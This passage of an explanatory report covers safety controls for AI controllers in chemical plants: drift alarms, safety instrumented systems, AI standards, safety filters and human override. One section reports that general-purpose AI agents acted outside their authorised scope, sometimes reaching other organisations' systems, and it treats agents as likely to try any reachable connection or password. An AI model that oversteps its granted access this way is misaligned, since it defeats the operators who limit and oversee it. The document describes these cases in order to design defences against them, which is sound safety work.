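Engineers can detect both problems from the residual, which is the measured value minus the predicted one. *Optimal sequential decision-making for error propagation mitigation in digital twins* (2026) uses residuals to distinguish normal operation, noisy sensors, gradual drift and a plant whose behaviour no longer matches the model. The remedy depends on which of these is happening. A drifting model may need retraining, but retraining on readings from a broken sensor would build the fault into the controller.

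Slow drift is hard to see from one day to the next, so it helps to add up small deviations. One standard method updates a running total each day:

S = max(0, S_previous + e − k)

Suppose e is the percentage by which the reactor's daily coolant use exceeds the prediction, and k is an allowance of 0.5. Each day, e − k is added to a running total, S, and an alarm sounds when S reaches 5. A steady excess of 1% adds 0.5 a day, so the alarm sounds on the tenth day, even though a 1% excess on any single day would not have caused concern.

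CISA advises operating companies to log the AI's inputs and outputs and set thresholds for reverting to non-AI control. It also wants vendors to disclose any sign that a product can give improper advice. The Darmstadt network had such a threshold. The rule-based controller took over if the temperature in a separate buffer tank, which the AI could not control directly, left the permitted range. The AI resumed control once the temperature returned to that range. In a production plant, automatic resumption could hide a controller that fails every night and recovers by morning. The system should count these episodes and, after the second or third, require a person's approval before the AI resumes control.

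The solvent plant's panel could require a renewed review if:

- the drift alarm sounds and repairing the sensors doesn't clear it
- the fallback takes over more than twice in a month
- the safety instrumented system acts while the AI is in control
- engineers change the equipment, or the feed leaves the range in the training data
- the vendor issues a new version or reports a defect
- the measured benefit stays below half of the prediction for three months

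A retrained controller needs new tests as well as a new approval. Researchers increasingly favour controllers that learn in service. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* describes one that controls the acidity of an algae reactor and was retrained daily. *Position* (2026) argues that deployed reinforcement learning should be continual, because a fixed policy cannot adapt to worn hardware or to conditions that never appeared in simulation. This is a good argument for retraining, but retraining weakens the statistical case for safety. A controller that changes daily never accumulates more than 24 hours without a failure, so the upper bound on its failure rate cannot fall below 3/24, or one failure every eight hours. Engineers can avoid this by freezing the policy between updates and putting each retrained copy through the test stages again.

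The panel should also compare results with the predictions in the proposal, which takes longer than people expect. Suppose daily output at the solvent plant varies with a standard deviation of 5%. If engineers compare 20 days before the change with 20 days after it, the 95% margin of error is about 3 percentage points. A measured gain of 3% would be consistent with both no gain and the promised 6%. Consecutive days also tend to resemble each other, so the real margin is wider.

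Predicted risks should also be compared with what happens. The analysis of the solvent plant used a cooling failure rate of once in ten years. If that rate is right, the chance of two failures in the first year is about 1 in 200. If cooling does fail twice that year, either the company has been unlucky or the rate was wrong, and the panel should redo the analysis without waiting for a third failure.

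### Changes that engineers cannot undo

Restoring an old setpoint does not repair an overheated catalyst or a corroded pipe, and the company cannot reinstall a burner it has sold for scrap. Engineers can still delay permanent steps until they have seen the evidence that might lead them to cancel those steps.

At the solvent plant, the crew would keep the burner and the old gas route in working order and fit valves that isolate the new return line. After a leak test with nitrogen, they would return 10% of the off-gas while the reactor stayed at 150 °C, then 25%, then 50%. The panel expects impurities to rise to 1.11 times the old level at 10%, 1.33 times at 25% and double at 50%. If samples at 25% show 1.6 times the old level, the model leaves out a source of impurity, and the crew can close the line before the level doubles. They would raise the temperature only after the gas loop had settled,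 and would install the larger relief valve before going above 155 °C. The panel reviews both changes together, but introducing them one at a time makes the cause of any trouble easier to find.

A temporary installation can test a change before the company pays for permanent equipment. Suppose the permanent pipework costs €2 million and engineers estimate a 30% chance that impurities will make it unusable. The expected loss is €600,000, so a €150,000 trial line is worth building if it would reveal the problem. The trial line needs a removal date and the same pressure calculations and supports as a permanent pipe, because temporary pipes can also fail, as the bypass at Flixborough did in 1974.

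Hold points, which ONR uses for nuclear modifications, work best just before a step that is expensive or impossible to reverse, such as cutting into the reactor wall or dismantling the burner. Work stops there unless a named person outside the project team approves the next step in writing. By then the company has usually spent most of the money and has contractors waiting, so the panel should write the conditions for stopping before construction begins. The budget should also cover returning to the old arrangement, because otherwise stopping is not a practical option.

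Changes that could cause slow damage need a longer trial. Engineers can hang small metal samples in the new gas line, remove one every few months and weigh it to measure how much has corroded. The company should keep the old burner serviceable, despite the expense, until the new line has lasted through at least one winter and the samples show little corrosion.

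## Technical limits on what the AI system can do

Reviews and trials make a dangerous action by an AI controller less likely, but no trial of practical length can show that one will never happen. Plants therefore also restrict what the controller can do. Engineers build some of these restrictions into the ordinary control system and others into the computer network. The safety instrumented system backs up all of these restrictions and acts regardless of the controller's outputs.

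### Why the safety system must be independent

Suppose the thermometer on the solvent plant's reactor reads 10 °C low, and the AI controller cuts the coolant because the reactor seems too cold. The safety instrumented system should shut the reactor down at 165 °C, but if it relies on the same thermometer, it won't act until the reactor reaches 175 °C.

IEC 61511, the international standard for safety instrumented systems in process plants, covers separation from measurement to action. According to The 61508 Association (2023), an industry body whose members help revise these standards, clause 11.2 deals with sensors, wiring, the logic solver (the computer that triggers a trip), and the valves that act on the process. Two separate computers offer little protection if both close the same valve and that valve sticks.

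The Association also says that separation makes the safety system easier to validate, stops revisions to the control system from affecting it, and reduces the amount of analysis. These practical benefits matter more with an AI controller, because each retraining revises the control logic. If a retrained model could affect the shutdown, engineers would have to reassess the shutdown after each retraining.

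Plants separate their safety systems from their control systems to different degrees. An air-gapped safety system has no data link to the control system, while an interfaced one exchanges data over a link. Integrated systems usually share a network and engineering tools, and one misused account with access to those tools could change both systems. Common systems run control and safety functions on the same hardware. An interfaced system is a sensible choice for a plant with an AI controller, provided that data flow only out of the safety system. Operators can then see why the safety system tripped, but nothing in the control system can alter it.

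Separate equipment can still fail for the same reason, for example if one technician miscalibrates both thermometers in the same way. HSE's *Control systems* recommends different technologies, independent utilities and separate test procedures. A relief valve is an example of a different technology, since pressure opens it without any software.

### Safety integrity levels

A safety integrity level (SIL) states how reliable a safety function must be. It applies to one function, such as "stop the feed at 165 °C", and not to the safety system as a whole. Lundteigen (2026), in *Functional Safety*, gives the ranges from IEC 61508, the general standard on which IEC 61511 builds:

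| Level | Probability of failure when needed (less than one demand a year) | Dangerous failures per hour (more frequent or continuous demand) |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 0.000001 to 0.00001 |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 0.0000001 to 0.000001 |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 0.00000001 to 0.0000001 |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 0.000000001 to 0.00000001 |

A safety function that fails about once in 200 demands (a probability of 0.005) is in the SIL 2 range. If the reactor trips once in ten years, the function will fail to prevent an accident about once in 2,000 years. An AI controller that drove the reactor to its trip point every year would raise the rate to about once in 200 years without changing the safety system. If trips became even more frequent, the function would move to the right-hand column, and engineers would have to assess it again.

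Manufacturers mainly use IEC 61508 to develop and certify equipment, while plant owners and their engineering contractors use IEC 61511. Under IEC 61511, the company starts with a hazard analysis and decides how much each safety function must reduce the risk, often using the layer of protection analysis that the review panel uses. It writes down the requirements, chooses fault-tolerant hardware, and validates the system on site. During operation, staff test the functions, record failures, and check that reliability still meets the target. While a function is out of service for repair, another measure must take its place.

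Reliability calculations leave out some failures, particularly design mistakes, so a higher safety integrity level (SIL) requires stricter methods for designing hardware and writing software as well as better reliability figures. The most worrying failures of trained models are of the kind these calculations leave out. A model that responds wrongly to a rare upset will do so every time that upset occurs, and a backup copy will make the same mistake.

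The operating record of AI controllers is also too short to show that they meet SIL 1, which for continuous operation requires fewer than 0.00001 dangerous failures an hour. Showing that with 95% confidence would take about 34 years of operation without a dangerous failure, compared with about four at Yokkaichi.

Engineers had similar doubts about ordinary software. Until the 1980s, safety systems used electromechanical relays, and when programmable controllers arrived, many specialists objected that software was less transparent, easier to modify and could contain faults that went unnoticed for years. Lundteigen describes how industry worked out safe ways to use software, which led to the first edition of IEC 61508 in 1998. Better methods may also resolve the objections to AI. But nobody can yet state what each number in a neural network should do, as a programmer can for each line of shutdown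 logic.

### What the standards allow for AI

*The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024, published by the British engineering institution IET) explains that safety arguments traditionally rely on proving that a system behaves deterministically and safely in all its functions. The methods used to build AI differ greatly from those that conventional safety standards recommend, so developers need other arguments for safety, though the paper doesn't claim that engineers already agree on what those should be.

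When ISO/IEC published *Artificial intelligence* (TR 5469) in January 2024, mature safety standards did not cover AI and some explicitly forbade it. The document is a technical report, so it offers guidance but sets no requirements. It sorts AI technology into three classes. Engineers can develop and check class I technology with existing safety standards. Class II also needs additional methods, and no known methods are sufficient for class III. One product can span several classes. For example, the software libraries that run a neural network may be class I while the trained network is class II or III.

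The report also grades how the AI is used. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), an identical Indian edition, contains the full grading scheme, which the examples here apply to the solvent plant.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Can make automatic decisions in the safety system | A model decides when to shut down the reactor |
| A2 | Works in the safety system without making such decisions | A model diagnoses a failing safety thermometer |
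| B1 | Helps develop a safety function that can decide automatically | A language model writes shutdown logic |
| B2 | Helps develop the safety system, with no automatic decisions | A language model drafts test reports |
| C | Is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly | The AI controller changes how often the reactor trips |
| D | Cannot affect the safety function | A model on a separate network forecasts solvent sales |

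Existing standards can cover class I technology at any usage level. Class II technology needs further requirements at levels A1 to C, and the report identifies no adequate set of requirements for class III at those levels. At level D, ordinary risk-reduction methods are enough for any class. Level D is also the only level at which the AI may keep learning while in service.

The solvent plant's AI controller is probably at level C, although an operating company might argue that its separate safety system puts it at level D. Separation prevents the controller from altering the shutdown, but not from making shutdowns more frequent, which is the report's example of level C. Level D requires control of the AI's behaviour as well as separation. At level C, engineers should freeze the controller between updates.

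New editions will turn some of this into requirements. Under the draft scope in BSI's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, the third edition of IEC 61508 would apply to class I software, and to class II software together with a new specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440. The draft includes no such route for class III software, although companies could still assign a SIL to the hardware that runs it. *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN, describes the first part of TS 22440 as requirements for AI inside safety functions, for conventional safety functions that protect AI-controlled systems, and for AI tools that help design safety functions.

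Neither the new IEC 61508 nor TS 22440 is a finished basis for approving an AI safety function. IEC had the final text of part 2 of IEC 61508 ready for formal approval in May 2026, and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date for the new edition. The comment period on part 3 of TS 22440, which contains worked examples, closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence*.

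CISA and its partner agencies are stricter about language models, which they say "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in industrial control. The agencies point out that these models can invent plausible but false information. For now, a plant has good reason to keep AI of any kind out of its shutdown logic. An AI controller can still run the process if conventional equipment limits the harm the controller can do.

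### Limits between the AI controller and the plant

The solvent plant might place these limits between its AI controller and the reactor. The figures are invented.

| Limit | Setting | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed range | Temperature setpoint between 149 °C and 151 °C | An extreme command |
| Rate of change | At most 0.1 °C a minute | A sudden swing, even within the range |
| Interlock | No increase in feed unless the coolant pump is running | An action that is safe only under certain conditions |
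| Timeout | Conventional control takes over if no valid command arrives for 10 seconds | A frozen AI computer that leaves an old command in place |
| Read-only access | The AI can read most instruments but write only two setpoints | Changes to equipment outside its task |
| No access to safety logic | No account or data path from the AI to the safety system | Changes to trip points or bypasses |

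At this rate limit, the controller needs 20 minutes to move the setpoint across its full range, which gives operators time to notice. The distributed control system should enforce these limits, because an update could remove a check inside the AI software. It should also record every command it rejects or trims, since a sudden rise in such commands is an early sign that the model no longer fits the plant.

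Most AI systems at a plant don't need any write access. CISA says that companies typically use predictive models close to the process, while language models typically run on business networks and may work on exported data. It prefers that the plant push data out through a one-way link and that the AI have no lasting connection back in. A system that forecasts maintenance or proposes new pipework is almost as useful under this arrangement, because a person can enter approved proposals into the plant's normal change procedure.

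An AI controller is harder to restrict because it must send commands back to the plant. The plant can route these commands through a gateway that accepts two numbers, checks them against the limits and discards everything else. CISA warns that problems with AI that directly influences control can escalate before operators notice, and advises companies to limit such control when no person is involved. It also recommends giving the AI its own identity in the logs. After an upset, engineers can then tell whether a command came from the AI, an operator or another program.

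### Runtime assurance

A fixed range applies the same limit at all times, although a command that is harmless when a tank is half empty may be dangerous when it is nearly full. Runtime assurance accounts for the process's current state. A simple program monitors the process while the AI controls it, and switches control to a backup controller when the process nears the limit of safe operation. The backup controller is simple enough for engineers to verify.

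The monitor must switch to the backup while the backup can still prevent an accident. For example, a tank might have a floor area of 10 m² and a maximum level of 5 m. Liquid flows in at 2.5 m³ a minute, and the backup can only close the inlet valve at a steady rate over three minutes. In the worst case, the outlet is completely blocked. While the valve closes, another 3.75 m³ enters and raises the level by 0.375 m, so the monitor must switch before the level passes 4.625 m. If it checks only once a minute, another 2.5 m³ could enter between checks, so the threshold falls to 4.375 m.

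The main advantage of this method is that engineers can do the calculation without knowing how the AI controller works. The result depends on the closing time of a valve, the largest possible inflow and the accuracy of a level gauge, all of which they can measure. The drawback is that the AI can no longer freely use about 0.6 m of the tank's depth. A faster valve would recover most of that depth and might be a better investment than an improved model.

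ISO/IEC TR 5469 includes switching mechanisms and supervision functions among its control measures for AI. If a company counts the monitor that supervises the AI as a layer of protection, it should develop that monitor to the reliability the company claims for it. The monitor should not replace the safety instrumented system, which needs its own level gauge and valve in case the valve used by the backup controller sticks.

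### The mathematics of a safety filter

A safety filter makes smaller and earlier corrections than a monitor that replaces the controller. It checks each command from the AI and changes it only as much as necessary. Engineers first define a function h of the plant's state x that is positive when the plant is safe and zero at the boundary. The safe set consists of all states for which

h(x) ≥ 0

For the tank, h is the remaining space below the maximum level. If the level is L, then h = 5 − L. The filter must keep h from becoming negative, but it should not stop the tank from filling when there is plenty of room. It does this by limiting how fast h may shrink:

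dh/dt ≥ −αh

The constant α sets how quickly the plant may approach the boundary. The level can rise quickly when h is large, but the permitted speed approaches zero as h does. Even if the AI controller always raises the level as fast as the filter allows, h decays as h(0)·e^(−αt) and never reaches zero.

Let u_AI be the AI controller's command and u the command that reaches the valve. The filter chooses the u that is closest to u_AI and still meets the condition:

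minimise (u − u_AI)² subject to dh/dt ≥ −αh

In the tank, the level rises at a rate equal to inflow minus outflow, divided by the floor area A. The condition therefore becomes

inflow − outflow ≤ A·α·h

At a level of 4.5 m, h is 0.5 m. With A = 10 m² and α = 0.1 per minute, inflow may exceed outflow by at most 10 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.5 m³ a minute. If the outflow is 2 m³ a minute and the AI controller requests an inflow of 3.2, the filter reduces it to 2.5. The filter would leave a request for 2.3 unchanged. At 4.9 m, inflow may exceed outflow by at most 0.1 m³ a minute.

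A reactor is harder to handle than a tank because opening a coolant valve cools the jacket first and the reactor later. The command therefore does not appear directly in the equation for the reactor's temperature, and engineers need a condition that accounts for its delayed effect. Limits can also conflict. If one filter requires less feed to protect the level and another requires more feed to keep a pump from running dry, there may be no command that satisfies both. The designers must decide beforehand which limit takes priority or whether the plant should shut down.

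### What filters cost and how well they work

Choosing α involves a trade-off. In the tank example, suppose the AI controller requests an inflow of 3.2 m³ a minute while the outflow is 2 m³ a minute. Without a filter, the level would rise from 4.5 m to 4.9 m in a little over three minutes.

| α (per minute) | Time from 4.5 m to 4.9 m | Final level if the outflow meter reads 0.2 m³ a minute too high | Level if the outlet blocks at 4.8 m and the inlet takes three minutes to close |
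|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 32 minutes | 5.40 m | 5.12 m |
| 0.1 | 16 minutes | 5.20 m | 5.13 m |
| 0.5 | 4 minutes | 5.04 m | 5.25 m |

None of the three settings lets the tank overflow if the measurements are perfect and the valve responds instantly, but all of them do if the meter is wrong or the valve is slow. A low α causes the longest delay and, surprisingly, is also the most affected by the wrong meter, because the filter lets the error of 0.2 m³ a minute accumulate further before correcting it. A high α lets the level rise fast until just below the limit, which leaves a slow valve less time to respond. Engineers can deal with both errors by giving the filter a lower limit. For example, α = 0.1 with a limit of 4.8 m would keep the level at or below 5 m despite the wrong meter.

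Researchers have tested safety filters mostly on robots, vehicles and simulated systems, and measurements from process plants are scarce. The Darmstadt heating trial is one of the closest examples, although its safeguard was a simple switch to conventional control rather than a filter. The switch protected only the buffer tank's temperature and did not stop the network's temperature from falling well below target.

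A useful plant trial would run the same AI controller through the same upsets with and without its filter. It would report how often and how far the process crossed each limit, how many commands the filter changed, and how much output the plant lost. Even with no violations in 500 simulated upsets, the true violation rate could still be 0.6%.

The number of corrected commands is especially informative. If the filter changes half of the AI's commands, it is doing much of the controlling, a job nobody trained or tuned it for. This can happen when developers train the AI with the filter on, because the policy may come to depend on it. Engineers should also examine the AI's commands before correction, since the valve would receive these if the filter failed.

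### What the limits miss

A filter can fail if its measurements are wrong. Suppose the level gauge reads 0.3 m low, so the tank is at 4.8 m when the gauge shows 4.5 m. With α = 0.1, the filter could let the tank overflow after about five minutes, while the gauge still shows 4.7 m. Comparing the gauge with the flow meters would not reveal the fault, because a constant error doesn't affect how fast the reading changes. A second gauge that works on a different principle would reveal it. CISA similarly suggests that staff learn to check AI outputs against other sensors and against what they can see, hear and feel.

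Like a digital twin, the filter's model of the plant can be wrong near the limits, particularly if engineers train it on operating data. TR 5469 warns that repeated training on common conditions can cause a model to overlook rare but critical ones. The model would then be least accurate in the conditions where the filter has to act.

A filter protects only against hazards included in h. The tank's filter limits the liquid level, but the AI controller could stay within that limit while mixing two liquids that react violently. The missing condition can only come from a hazard review. A filter can also allow slow harm, such as corrosion from months spent near a temperature limit, because the controller never exceeds a limit.

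Finally, an AI system may propose changing the limits. Many optimisers calculate how much profit would rise if a limit were slightly looser. The solvent plant's system might report that each additional degree is worth €400 a day, but this figure excludes the extra risk unless someone has put an estimate of it into the calculation. People could also loosen a limit without changing its stated value. Raising α from 0.1 to 0.5 leaves the tank's maximum at 5 m but allows five times as much excess inflow at 4.5 m. Plants should treat α, safety margins, timeouts and sensor settings as limits too, and require the same approval for changes to them. The AI system may propose such changes but should not be able to make them.

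### Agents that exceeded their authorised scope

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that some of their AI agents had acted outside their authorised scope, in some cases affecting other organisations' computer systems. These were general-purpose agents that could use software tools, very different from a controller that can only adjust two valves. The cases are relevant to plants that want to use such agents to analyse data, write control code or prepare proposals.

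The operating company should assume that an agent may try any connection or password within its reach, because an instruction to stay out of the plant network does not block access, and neither does a developer's assurance that the agent runs in isolation. The company can keep the agent outside the plant network, give it exported data that contain no passwords or network details, and have a separate team test the isolation before use and after every major change. If the agent needs to run experiments, engineers can give it a simulator with no connection to the real controls.

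An agent can also affect a plant it has no access to, for example when an engineer copies its control code into the distributed control system. TR 5469 assigns level B1 or B2 to an AI tool that helps develop a safety function, even if the tool never connects to the finished system. Someone who did not use the agent should check the agent's code line by line and test it on separate equipment before an engineer loads it.

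CISA advises companies to ask whether AI products can run on site without constant access to the vendor's cloud, and to keep the ability to disable AI features. If a plant can't operate without a vendor's AI service, the company will find it hard to disconnect that service when something goes wrong. The company should therefore practise disconnecting it during normal operation and confirm that the fallback keeps the process stable.

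## Human monitoring and override

Technical limits block only the commands that engineers thought to forbid, so operators have to watch for other problems, such as a pump that sounds wrong or a valve that the AI controller keeps opening for no obvious reason. Their ability to intervene effectively depends on how much time remains and whether they still know how to run the plant without the AI.

### Four ways to intervene

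"Override" can mean refusing a proposal, pausing the AI controller, reversing something it did, or shutting the plant down. At the solvent plant, these four powers might look like this:

| Power | Who holds it | How fast it works | State it leaves behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse a proposal | The operator for a setpoint in the safe range, the panel or board for larger changes | No deadline in most cases | The plant as it was |
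| Pause the AI controller | Any control-room operator | Seconds | The fallback runs the reactor from wherever the AI left it |
| Reverse an action | The operator for setpoints, engineers for software and equipment | Seconds to enter a setpoint, an hour for the reactor to settle | Roughly the earlier state, with any spoiled product still in the tanks |
| Shut down the plant | Any control-room operator, or the safety instrumented system | Seconds to close the valves, days to restart | No production, and vessels full of hot solvent |

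Refusal is usually the safest of the four because the AI system has not changed anything yet. The software should treat silence as refusal, so that a request lapses if the operator is busy with an alarm. But refusal carries a risk when the AI system proposes more coolant for a reactor that is heating up, because the reactor will keep heating while nobody answers.

Pausing an AI controller takes some preparation. If the coolant valve stays where the AI left it, nothing controls the temperature. If a PID loop takes over, the valve may jump, because the loop's integral term adds up past errors and may have grown very large while the loop was idle. For example, if the AI has the valve 40% open and the idle loop's output has risen to 90%, the valve would jump by half its travel at handover. Control engineers prevent this by making the idle loop track the actual valve position. If the proportional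 term is 3% at handover, the loop sets its integral term to 37%, and the valve stays at 40%.

Operators should undo an AI controller's changes in reverse order, which requires a log that lists its actions in sequence. If the controller raised the coolant flow and then the feed rate, an operator who undoes the coolant change first leaves the reactor with more feed than its cooling can handle.

### Why shutting down is not always safe

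When a crew cuts the feed to a hot reactor, the liquid inside keeps reacting and giving off heat. If the same shutdown also stops the stirrer or the coolant pump, the reactor can overheat after everyone believes it is safe. Metal contracts as it cools, so joints may leak, and heavy liquids can solidify in the pipes. Neighbouring units lose their feed or steam and may shut down automatically. The crew must then restart the plant, which carries its own risks. At Flixborough, a bypass pipe ruptured during a restart.

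Offshore platforms have similar problems. Gerhard Koch of the equipment maker Siemens Energy writes in the trade magazine POWER that pumps, compressors and subsurface drives there must stop and restart in a precise sequence, and that one misstep can lose up to a week of production. That potential commercial loss gives crews a reason to hesitate before shutting equipment down.

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), which strongly influenced later work on automation, argues that the response to a failure should depend on the process. If shutting down is simple and inexpensive, the plant should do it automatically. If the process can tolerate several minutes of delay while an operator works out what is wrong, the operator can shut it down. Failures that develop within seconds need a reliable automatic response. If engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure would be unacceptable,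 the paper argues that the plant should not be built.

Pausing the AI is often better than shutting down the plant, provided that the fallback works. CISA and its partner agencies advise companies to keep a way to return to conventional automation or manual control, and to explain in their safety and incident procedures how to bypass or replace the AI. A fallback can become less reliable even if nobody changes it. For example, engineers may have tuned the PID loop for a feed rate that the plant stopped using two years ago. At Yokkaichi, the fallback is a person adjusting two valves by hand about every 15 minutes. After more than four years of AI control, a shift may include people who have never done that job.

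### A time budget for the solvent plant

An override works only if

detection + diagnosis + decision + action + process response < time to the limit

Suppose the reactor's coolant pump fails. As in the panel's analysis, a reactor that starts at 150 °C reaches its automatic shutdown temperature of 165 °C in 15 minutes, but one that starts at 158 °C reaches it in about four minutes. In both cases, the high-temperature alarm sounds 4 °C above the normal temperature. The other times are invented.

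| Step | At 150 °C (minutes) | At 158 °C (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Detection: the alarm sounds | 4 | 2 |
| Diagnosis: the operator finds the failed pump | 4 | 4 |
| Decision: pause the AI and use the spare pump | 1 | 1 |
| Action: start the pump and open its valve | 1 | 1 |
| Process response: the temperature stops rising | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 13 | 11 |
| Time available | 15 | 4 |

The operator's override works at 150 °C with two minutes to spare, but at 158 °C the operator needs seven more minutes than are available, even with the same button, training and authority. An alarm on the coolant flow would sound almost at once and save the two minutes of detection, but the operator would still be about five minutes short. Only an automatic response is fast enough at 158 °C, so the panel shouldn't count the operator as a safeguard at that temperature.

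Even at 150 °C, the two-minute margin is shorter than a five-minute call to a manager for permission. At Yokkaichi, operators who already had the authority to stop the AI phoned to ask whether they could. An operating company should therefore state in advance that nobody needs permission to pause the controller, and rehearse pausing it.

Process safety engineers commonly require at least 10 minutes between an alarm and the harm before they count an operator's response as a layer of protection, and many companies require more. The solvent plant narrowly passes this test at 150 °C, with 11 minutes between the alarm and the shutdown temperature. At 158 °C it has less than two minutes. Under stricter British nuclear practice, designs should need no human action for about 30 minutes after a fault.

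### How alarms use up the time

The diagnosis time in the table assumes the operator can see which alarm matters. If 20 alarms arrive together and each takes 10 seconds to read, the operator loses more than three minutes and the override at 150 °C fails too.

The two best-known guides on alarms are EEMUA 191, from an association of industrial equipment users, and the American standard ISA-18.2. Both treat an average of about one alarm per operator every 10 minutes as acceptable, and about two every 10 minutes as the most an operator can manage over long periods. ISA-18.2 counts more than 10 alarms in 10 minutes as a flood. The averages are for planning, and a crew can still miss an important alarm when alarms are infrequent.

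An AI system that predicts faults adds more alarms. CISA warns that false alarms distract operators and can lead to further errors, and it advises companies to compare the expected number of false alarms with the number of real faults. Suppose a model checks the reactor once a minute and raises a false alarm in 1% of its checks. It will produce about 14 false alarms a day, or 430 a month. If a real fault occurs once a month, an operator who dismisses every alarm will be right more than 99% of the time. The guides allow an average of 144 alarms a day, so the plant could meet the standard even as its operators learned to ignore the AI.

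### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge observed that designers who consider operators unreliable automate whatever they can and leave the rest to people. In a highly automated plant, the two remaining tasks are monitoring the automation and taking over when it fails.

Taking over from an automated system requires skills that fade without use. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, while a beginner makes it swing above and below the target. Bainbridge argued that after years of only watching, the expert may perform like the beginner, and can't easily tell whether a swing comes from a fault in the plant or from a clumsy correction. Operators also take over when something is already wrong, which calls for more skill than usual.

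The operator also needs to know the current state of the plant. Bainbridge noted that operators of manually controlled plants might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who suddenly has to take over from an AI controller at the solvent plant has less time than that before the reactor shuts down.

Monitoring is also difficult. Bainbridge cited studies in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour when little happened on it. Making them write down readings doesn't solve the problem, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. Real operators do more than watch one screen, so the half-hour figure may not apply exactly to them, but it is a good reason not to rely on someone spotting a rare fault by eye.

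Automation can also hide a fault by compensating for it. Suppose deposits build up in the solvent plant's cooler and the AI controller gradually opens the coolant valve from 40% to 95%. The temperature stays at 150 °C until the valve can open no further. An operator who watches only the temperature would see no sign of the fault until it had become an emergency, so the valve position needs an alarm too.

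The hardest problem for operators is knowing what to compare the controller with. A company installs automation because it outperforms people, then asks people to judge whether it is performing well. Bainbridge thought they could judge only whether its decisions seemed acceptable overall, and she was writing about computers that followed rules engineers could write down. Operators have even less to check a trained policy against, and the one at Yokkaichi moved the valves in ways the crew had not thought of.

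Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation may need the greatest investment in training, because its operators get so little practice. She based her argument on a small number of older studies and did not measure how quickly control-room skills fade. Later experiments add some evidence but do not measure this either.

### Experiments on AI support and takeover

*Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the experiments closest to real control-room conditions. The researchers recruited 92 people, mostly chemical engineering students, to handle faults on a simulated formaldehyde plant, and analysed data from 87. One group had a basic alarm system. A second had prioritised alarms, a third had prioritised alarms and on-screen procedures, and a fourth had both plus an AI system that detected faults early and recommended steps suited to the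 situation.

Two of the faults threatened the pressure in a methanol tank. With these, the AI group reacted and recovered faster than the group with on-screen procedures (p < 0.001). The third fault set off a flood of alarms, and participants had to keep the reactor from overheating for 18 minutes until a field crew could repair the cooling. The AI group acknowledged more of these alarms but did not make significantly fewer errors (p = 0.176). With 21 people in each group, the experiment could have been too small to detect a moderate benefit.

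Prioritising the alarms, without AI, reduced errors during the alarm flood (p = 0.034). This result calls for some caution because Amazu and colleagues made 31 comparisons between the two groups, and one or two would be expected to fall below 0.05 by chance. They also describe recovery with AI as faster in all scenarios, although they did not measure recovery time in the third. The published comparisons give p-values but not effect sizes, so it is unclear how many minutes the AI saved.

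*Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024) describes a related experiment with 47 participants on the same kind of simulator. It reports lower perceived workload and better awareness of the plant's state with AI support. The two teams share several members, so this is not fully independent confirmation. The paper also summarises a nuclear study with clearer effect sizes, in which 32 graduate students made 25% fewer errors and took 25% less time to decide with a decision support system.

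These experiments suggest that advice helps with single, recognisable faults, but they don't test the kind of takeover that worried Bainbridge. In the tank scenarios, the fault began one minute after the start, so participants were alert and expected trouble. None of the participants had spent months watching an AI controller run the plant successfully, and most were students, who had no long-practised skill to lose.

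Evidence on overreliance comes mainly from other fields. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors and people recruited online judged teaching questions with an AI's suggested answer. When the AI was wrong, the tutors were wrong 66.0% of the time and the online participants 75.5%. People without AI suggestions did significantly better on the same questions. Experience helped but did not prevent most errors, as with the radiologists who read mammograms.

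The evidence on lost skill is also indirect. *Brainrot* (2026) reviews a study of doctors who examine the bowel with a camera, in which continued exposure to AI assistance substantially reduced their ability to do the task. It also discusses an experiment with 52 novice programmers and argues that AI assistants can interfere with learning a skill. A plant faces both problems, since experienced operators may lose skill and new ones may never develop it. How fast either happens in a control room is unknown. Doctors use the visual skill of finding growths on a screen many times a day, whereas operators might need to rescue a reactor once in several years.

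Britain's HSE is studying the question more directly through its ThinkSHARP project, which investigates cognitive offloading (letting a tool do thinking that people would otherwise do themselves) in major-hazard industries and critical infrastructure. HSE (2026) announced in March that the consultancy Emlyn Square was running an anonymous ten-minute survey of engineering and safety professionals, open until 17 April, with interviews to follow. The project is funded by the UK's AI Security Institute and listed as work for 2026/27, and no results appear to be public yet. The survey can show how professionals use AI and what worries them, but people are poor judges of how much their own skills have faded. Measuring skill loss would require repeated tests of the same operators with the AI switched off.

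### Drills without the AI system

Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in every shift, or using a simulator if that was impractical. At Yokkaichi's old rate of one adjustment every 15 minutes, an operator makes only four adjustments per valve in an hour of manual control. If five crews take turns running the column by hand for one 12-hour shift a month, each crew makes 48 adjustments per valve in its shift but waits five months for the next. The company could start with the 12-hour drill and hold it more often if crews get worse between sessions.

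A drill should have a measurable standard for passing. On a column like Yokkaichi's, the crew might have to keep the level within 10% of its target for four hours at normal output. If the crew can do this only at 80% of normal output, the company should write that limit into the fallback procedure and reduce the feed whenever it pauses the AI. The crew should run the first drills in stable conditions with an experienced operator present.

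Operators should practise handling dangerous upsets on a simulator. A simple one can teach the basic behaviour of a process, but Bainbridge thought that operators needed a highly realistic one to learn fast, accurate reactions. Simulators and written procedures can't cover faults that nobody has imagined, so operators also need to practise general strategies, such as reducing the feed while they work out what is wrong.

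### How much authority the AI should have

The December 2025 guidance from CISA and its partner agencies is voluntary. It holds people ultimately responsible for safety and tells companies to limit active control by AI when no person is in the loop. Where an AI system actively updates control logic, the agencies suggest intervention points, at which a person joins the decision. Three kinds of trigger can create such a point:

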